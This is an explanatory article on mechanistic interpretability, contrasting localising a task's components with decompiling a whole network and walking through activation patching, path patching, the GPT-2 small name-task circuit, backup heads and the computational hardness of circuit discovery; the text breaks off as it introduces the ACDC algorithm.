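# Locating the parts of a neural network that perform a task, and how this differs from decompiling the whole model

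## What is the difference between locating a task in a network and decompiling the network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior is determined by long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than by written instructions as in ordinary software. Its designers choose the layout and the training data, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the resulting program, and reading the weights reveals almost nothing about why the network gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those answers by what happens inside the network.

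Localisation means finding which internal parts of a trained network a given behaviour depends on. Decompilation means recovering a readable description of all the network's computation, accurate on all its inputs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats localising a behaviour as "a natural first step" towards analysing a network's mechanisms. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states the larger aim of specifying a network's computation completely, possibly in a format as explicit as pseudocode, the half-English notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. It is less clear whether enough localised behaviours would ever add up to a decompiled network, which depends partly on what the network's parts are like.

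### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Its weights stay fixed after training, while its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the text and the scores, differ from text to text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out a way of describing this architecture that much later work has adopted.

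Their description centres on the residual stream. At each position in the text, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector initially represents the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

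Attention layers and MLP layers alternate along the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head moves information from one position in the text to another. The output of a head at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position *j*. The two matrices determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The attention pattern *A* determines where the head copies from, and the head computes it by comparing a "query" vector at position *i* with a "key" vector at each position *j*. A full account of a head has to cover both matters, since either can change without the other.

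Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each hidden unit, called an MLP neuron, becomes active when the residual stream at its position contains a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with these layers than with attention, and for most of the paper they studied transformers without MLP layers.

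### Tasks, ablations and circuits

The network can be treated as a graph. Its nodes are components, which are whatever units researchers divide the network into for study, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious nodes, but researchers also use units they must first extract, such as learned features or pieces of weight matrices.

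To look for a behaviour in the graph, researchers first define a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour on them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose sentences that mention two people and break off just before naming the one who receives something. For example, one sentence starts with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The score was the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

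An ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the score changes. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the component's usual output. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar and where names appear, but removes information about which name occurs twice. A related method, activation patching, replaces the component's output with its output from a run on a different input.

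A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The formal definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only a subgraph with at least one path from the input nodes to the output nodes, so many useless subgraphs also qualify. To test the claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, run the task again and compare the score with that of the full model. The closeness of the match is called the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 heads, which make up 1.1% of the possible nodes when each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence.

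### The comparison with software

Researchers took the word "decompilation" from software, along with much of how they describe their work. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared their work to a programmer's attempts to turn complicated binaries into readable source code. A binary is a file of instructions that a processor runs. A compiler produces it from source code written by people, usually dropping the variable names and comments. It is easy to translate a binary into assembly language, a plain listing of its instructions, but recovering something like the source code is hard because someone has to work out what each stored value stands for and what each stretch of instructions is for.

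*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program in detail. The parameters correspond to the binary, the network architecture to the processor, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, corresponds to a variable. In this comparison, researchers start out like an engineer with a complete assembly listing. They can follow a run of the model step by step and inspect every weight and activation. Nelson Elhage writes on his blog, Made of Bugs, that they lack the higher-level algorithms and names that would help people predict the model's behaviour.

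A decompilation has to be readable as well as complete, because the weights already describe the network exactly on every input. A table of inputs and outputs would also be exact, but it would be too long to read, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different texts of only ten tokens. Olah points out that programmers face the same problem and get around it, because code is a short description of what a program does on more inputs than anyone could check one by one. He hopes for a similar description of networks, and expects it to be at least as hard to obtain as one for a large, complicated program.

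Experts in reverse engineering software rarely decompile a whole program and regard the attempt as a massive waste of time, according to Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had assumed that they aimed to recover all the source code, which suggests the same goal for a neural network. He published his notes from a call with Yona as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes, and the expert usually wants one thing from them, such as a security flaw or the function that handles a certain input, and tries to translate as few instructions as possible to find it. Instead of tracing every variable from place to place, as beginners do, experts run the program on many inputs, guess how a programmer would have built it, and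 look for inputs that would distinguish between their guesses. They read closely only when they have found the part that matters.

Yona's example was an engineer who wants Photoshop to run without a valid serial number. The program contains code that checks the number, but nobody outside the company knows where it is. Entering a wrong number makes a pop-up window appear. On Windows, a program can open such a window by calling the system function MessageBoxA. The engineer therefore finds the places in the program that create pop-ups and sets a breakpoint at each, which makes a debugger halt the program when it gets there. When the engineer enters a wrong number, the program halts at one of these breakpoints, which identifies the relevant call. The debugger also shows the call stack, the chain of function calls that led to this point. One of those functions usually contains the decision to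 reject the number.

At this stage the engineer knows which code to read but hasn't read it yet. They don't know how the check works. They also don't know how Photoshop blurs an image, and may never need to. Nanda was surprised by how much weight Yona put on choosing a part to study, but found it matched his own sense that much of what he wants to do with a network is localise the parts relevant to a specific task.

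### Where the comparison fails

Nanda's notes also describe a large difference between ordinary programs and neural networks. Reverse engineers mostly care about how a program represents its inputs, and these representations are largely standard, whereas in a neural network they are hard to find and finding them takes up much of the effort. For example, an image has a height and a width, and programs decompress it with well-known operations. Decompression uses a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most other code, so if the image-loading code calls a block of such multiplications, that block is very probably a decompression routine.

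Olah's essay explains why researchers cannot leave this for later. A line of code such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing what both activations represent. Variables are easier to identify in a program than in a network, since most bytes in memory hold a single thing, partly because hardware works best that way. The activation functions in some network layers favour one concept per neuron, but researchers have found many neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. The residual stream lacks even that tendency, since rotating its axes, along with every matrix that connects to it, would not change the model's outputs.

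Recent work has reopened the question of how serious this obstacle is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argue that individual neurons are much easier to read than earlier work assumed.

The guesswork also differs. Yona advises engineers to put themselves in the mind of the programmer, but a trained network has no programmer, and it can find solutions that a person would not think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and wrap round, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

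### Where, how, and everything else

The serial-number case raises three separate questions: where a computation happens, how it works there, and what everything else in the program does. An experiment by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is small enough to show all three in a network. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

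To find where the model does this, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task with every other node frozen at its average value over the training text. After further pruning by hand, 12 nodes and 9 connections remained, and these complete the task almost perfectly. The nodes belong to two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in a much later layer. When the researchers instead ablated the few nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell severely. The work up to this point localises the task.

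Working out how the circuit works took closer reading, with patching experiments to check the description of each node. One neuron is a quote detector, whose output is positive on an opening mark of either kind. The other classifies the mark, with a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. The attention head uses the detector's signal as its key, so from the end of the string it attends back to the opening mark. It uses the classifier's signal as its value and copies it to the final position, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

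This kind of answer supports predictions that a list of nodes alone could not. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues found that a model keeps track of nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When they tested this, the unpruned model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

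Locating a task's circuit leaves the rest of the network almost entirely unexplained. The string-closing mechanism consists of two neurons and two channels of an attention head, which have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 belong to computations that the account leaves out. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. The researchers also froze thousands of other nodes. This test shows that the model can choose a quotation mark without those nodes varying, but it doesn't show what they do. The bracket-counting circuit has many more connections to the rest of the network: 283 from its six main channels, and another 1,217 from 59 components that the short description omits. A decompilation would have to account for all of these.

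Méloux and colleagues similarly divide an explanation into a "where", the location in the network, and a "what", the algorithm that runs there. Some researchers look for the circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for where it could be running. Answering one question does not determine the answer to the other. In tiny networks trained on simple logical functions, Méloux and colleagues found single circuits that fitted several incompatible interpretations equally well.

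### How much an account covers

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network as three steps: breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, the engineer improves the hypotheses or tries a different division into parts. Locating a task requires dividing the network into parts and testing which ones matter for the task, but it doesn't require describing what those parts do. Decompiling the network requires all three steps for every part.

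Most published work falls between locating a task and decompiling the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues note that how much of the network researchers need to describe, for which inputs, and in how much detail depends on their goal. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require describing it on only a narrow range of inputs, while formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, might require covering all inputs.

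| Account | Inputs | Components | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number search | A wrong serial number | Functions on the call stack | Their place in the program |
| Name task of Wang and colleagues | Sentences from 15 templates | 26 of 144 attention heads, no MLP neurons | The job of each group of heads |
| String closing of Gao and colleagues | Python strings with single or double quotes | 12 nodes and 9 connections | The job of each node and connection |
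| Full decompilation | All | All | A readable algorithm |

Wang and colleagues explained in detail how the attention heads in their circuit cooperate to find the name that occurs only once, but they left the MLP layers running and did not study them closely. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on components that their explanation does not cover.

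One might hope to decompile a network by locating one task after another until nothing is left over. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this is an effective route, because people define the tasks and the network may divide up its work quite differently. They suggest trying to learn the division from the network itself. Another difficulty is that nobody can search for the components of a task that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they set out the aim of decompiling the whole network. Developers and users were still discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training, and a readable version of the whole network might reveal such capabilities more systematically.

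The main argument against decompiling the whole model is that it would take too many resources. Gao and colleagues think that understanding a frontier model over the whole range of its training text would take a prohibitive amount of computing power. They propose to reduce this by "seeking to understand less", focusing on narrow but important sets of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues already thought that the full reverse engineering of large models was a very long way off. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved their effort from full reverse engineering to nearer-term problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

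## How do researchers test which components a task depends on?

To find the components behind a task, researchers change a component's output in the middle of a run and measure how the model's answer changes. The most common way to do this is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

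1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The researchers save its activations.
2. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one component's output with the output they saved from the clean run.

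If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", scaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

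Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises it to 1.5, the effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so that head's output restores three quarters of the behaviour. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome". Repeating the third run for every head, or for every layer at every position in the text, maps where the relevant information is.

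Activation patching finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that "The Colosseum is in" carries several pieces of information at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a certain landmark and that it states a location. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Setting a component's output to zero can't separate these kinds of information, because it removes everything the component was contributing.

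In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of the method called causal tracing to study how language models recall facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the residual stream. They then restored several neighbouring MLP layers together, and the effect peaked in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, adding noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one. Restoring several layers together also usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the same layers' separate effects, so the effects of single components do not simply add up. These results do not establish whether these layers are good places to edit a fact.

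### Breaking and restoring a behaviour

The three runs above test whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore a behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, researchers can copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and warn that neither result implies the other.

Redundancy is one reason. Suppose that heads A and B both copy "Paris" to the end of the prompt and that either one is enough for the full answer. With the logit differences used above, overwriting either head alone in the clean run leaves the score at 3, because the other still supplies the answer. The breaking test therefore misses both heads, although overwriting them together would lower the score to −3. In the corrupted run, restoring either head alone raises the score from −3 to 3.

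The results are reversed when the task needs both heads. Breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back because the other still has its corrupted value.

| Arrangement | Break A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | No change | Behaviour returns |
| The task needs both A and B | Behaviour fails | No change |

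*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output in a restoring test to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere.

 The case where the task needs both heads allows another explanation, since the component may carry half of what the model requires.

A component's depth in the network also affects whether restoring it works. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output reflects both words and the head's copying. Restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still missing. The breaking test finds the head, the neuron and both words. A successful restoration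 may therefore identify only a single slice through a circuit, and finding the components that feed the slice requires further tests.

### Testing one connection

Overwriting a head's output changes the residual stream that all later components read, so the effect can reach the answer by many routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sending head to a receiving component. For the name task, it works as follows:

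1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and save those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the second sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

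Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through them. The change in logit difference in the last run measures the connection from sender to receiver, including any MLP layers in between. The receiver can be the final logits or just the query, key or value of a head, so researchers can separate what determines where a head attends from what determines which information it copies.

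Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect it directly while B amplifies A's signal. Cutting the direct connection from A to the output changes the answer only in the second arrangement. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends the technique into a general formalism for claims about which paths matter. But testing every complete path from input to output is often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

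### Choices that change the answer

The choice of corrupted prompt can change which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts from the name task, such as the one in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored the heads by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", almost every variant of the method found all three. The second corruption changes the names but keeps their positions, so it highlights the heads that handle the names.

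Noise causes a different problem by disrupting the attention of those three heads. On clean sentences, they give 0.58 of their attention to the right name on average. Swapping one name for another preserves this pattern with the roles reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. They recommend swapping in similar words where possible.

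The replacement value in an ablation can also change which parts belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only character positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection falls outside the circuit. Replacing it with zero breaks the model, which puts the connection inside the circuit. Both results are valid because the two ablations define different tasks. In the name task, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while one found with mean ablation can leave it out.

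The results also depend on how researchers score a patch's effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After the swap to "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two harmful heads when they used probability, but found both with the logit difference. The logit difference can mislead too, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

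A score may also fail to track the behaviour researchers care about. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Their score was the logit for the correct option minus the logit for the option containing the irrelevant number. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its correlation with the shift in the models' answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Where the correlation is low, a circuit for the score may explain little of the behaviour. Using gradient approximations to patching, they also found that selecting connections recovered the effect with smaller circuits than selecting whole components. On a summary scale from 0 to 1, their best method for connections reached 0.92 to 0.97, and the equivalent method for components reached 0.60 to 0.71.

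### The name task in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object. The researchers filled their 15 templates with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, using both orders of the two names. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

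A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that roughly match these steps. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that mattered at each stage and then studying what those heads did.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record "John" at the word after the first "John" |
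| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

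The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The first patching experiment tested each head's direct connection to the logits at the end of the sentence. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, clearly raised the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' value and output matrices to the residual stream at the position of a name and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because this test uses the weights directly, it supports the label "name mover" independently of the patching results.

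Two other heads lowered the logit difference. They score 98% on the same copying test when the sign of their output is reversed, so they suppress the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these the S-inhibition heads, after the subject (S), John. These heads mostly attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and they pass on which name is repeated and where it first occurred.

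To measure the signals separately, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With different names in the same places, the position signal survived but the name signal did not, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing only the position signal took it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

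$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed signal. Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name. Putting extra text before the sentence made no difference, which suggests the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John".

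The position signal comes from two groups of heads active at the second "John". The duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to the word after it, where the output of the previous token heads indicates that "John" came just before. Earlier research had described induction heads as continuing a repeated pattern, raising the logit of B after text of the form "A B … A", but in this circuit they mainly indicate position. Patching both groups from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

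### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and every node outside it is set to its average value, and let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model $M$.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a circuit can pass this test with important parts missing. For example, if a model has two redundant mechanisms, a circuit containing only one of them would pass.

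Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after researchers damage both in the same way. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the circuit omits a redundant mechanism, some choice of $K$ will stop the circuit from working while the full model carries on. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The differences were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which built up $K$ step by step to make the difference as large as possible, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score on the task. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

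The minimality test checks whether every part of the circuit is necessary. For each head $v$, researchers look for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ along with $K$ changes the score noticeably compared with removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Two of the backup heads barely passed, because removing them lowered the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is fairly lenient, because researchers can choose a different $K$ for each head.

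Faithfulness by itself establishes little about a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's. The smaller circuit did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

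The figure of 87% also depends on the procedure. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, which arguably fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well above 100%. Using values from other sentences instead of averages lowered the scores. Results varied widely across individual sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

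### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although removing the heads that write the answer would be expected to ruin the model's performance. They ran path patching again on the ablated model and found other heads writing the name. They selected the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like weak name movers, while the other four have more varied attention patterns. After the ablation, both negative name movers also suppressed the right name less, and one began to support it.

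*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines one of the eight, head 6 in layer 10. In the intact model, this head already puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Removing the main name movers raises its contribution to 0.21.

Such backups can mislead anyone who ranks components by testing them one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw. In GPT-2 small, a breaking test gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the main ones 0.14. When the researchers also held samples of later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

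The effect also occurs outside GPT-2 small and sentences about names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

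Later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lower it less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. Together, the two mechanisms restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. A breaking test therefore usually still detects an important component, but shows perhaps a third of its real effect.

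Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way.

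*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads one after another from Pythia-410M, a small open language model. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress the copied answer suppressed it less. Blocking only the direct signal from the removed heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the backup heads must be reacting to more than the absence of that signal. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish such backups from the alternative circuits they found for the same task, which they believe are part of the model's normal operation.

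### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Several steps in the name task are still unexplained. Wang and colleagues did not work out what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads turn a match into a position signal. The MLP layers also remain largely unexplored. The task depends on them, although ablating any single one after the first did little harm.

The circuit also covers only how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names in these sentences, not the mechanism that makes a name likely to come next. The logit difference measures only the choice between names, and the averages used in the ablations keep the information that a name should come next.

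The circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model handles slightly different sentences. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as one saying that Mary had a good day. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Knowing the circuit helped the researchers decide where to look for a weakness, although they admit that someone could have found these examples without it. They could not fully explain the failure, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original templates.

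Even the heads with clear roles have other functions. On random sequences of tokens repeated twice, most of the name movers and backup name movers help predict the next token, though the sequences have no grammar and rarely contain a name. In ordinary web text, one of the duplicate token heads mostly attends to the current word, but attends to an earlier mention when that word is a repeated name. A decompilation of GPT-2 small would have to explain these other functions, the MLP layers, and the remaining 118 heads.

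## Can the search for a task's components be automated?

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by running many patching experiments, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A program could run such experiments unsupervised, but exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output, so testing each one on 1,000 prompts takes about 32 million runs.

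Testing components one at a time also misses how they act together, as the backup heads showed. A complete account would require testing every combination, which means $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone, that is about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> runs per prompt, so any automated method has to skip almost all of the combinations.

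### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An algorithm might find the smallest circuit without testing every candidate. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this possibility for multilayer perceptrons in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. Their local problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most *u* units gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Their global problem, which is closer to decompilation, requires the same output on every possible input.

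They proved that both problems are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. One of their proofs starts from the clique problem, which is to decide, from a record of who knows whom, whether some *k* people all know one another. From any such record they build a network with one neuron per person, one per pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a circuit of $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons suffices exactly when such a group of *k* people exists. When *k* is 5, the circuit has 17 neurons: ten for the pairs, five for the people and the two extra ones. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the clique problem fast, and no known method does that.

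The problems remain hard even when the search is limited to small circuits, or when the size of the weights or the number of inputs and outputs is limited. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that approximate versions of the problems are intractable.

Their later paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), covers more problems. Many of these are also intractable, but some weaker ones are not. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it, though it may also contain unnecessary units. To find one for a single input, an algorithm can consider removing the network's units one after another, in any order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so some single removal must break it. Testing the network with the first half of the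 units removed shows which half of the order contains such a removal, and repeated halving finds it after about 15 tests in a network of 32,000 units.

These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs were built to encode cliques, and a trained network may have structure that makes the search much easier. The proofs also require a circuit to reproduce the model's outputs exactly, whereas researchers usually accept one that roughly matches the model's average score. The results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, but not one that often finds a small and useful circuit. In practice, researchers usually can't confirm that a circuit found by an automated method is the smallest.

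### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual procedure into an algorithm called ACDC, which later work has used as a standard comparison. It works as follows:

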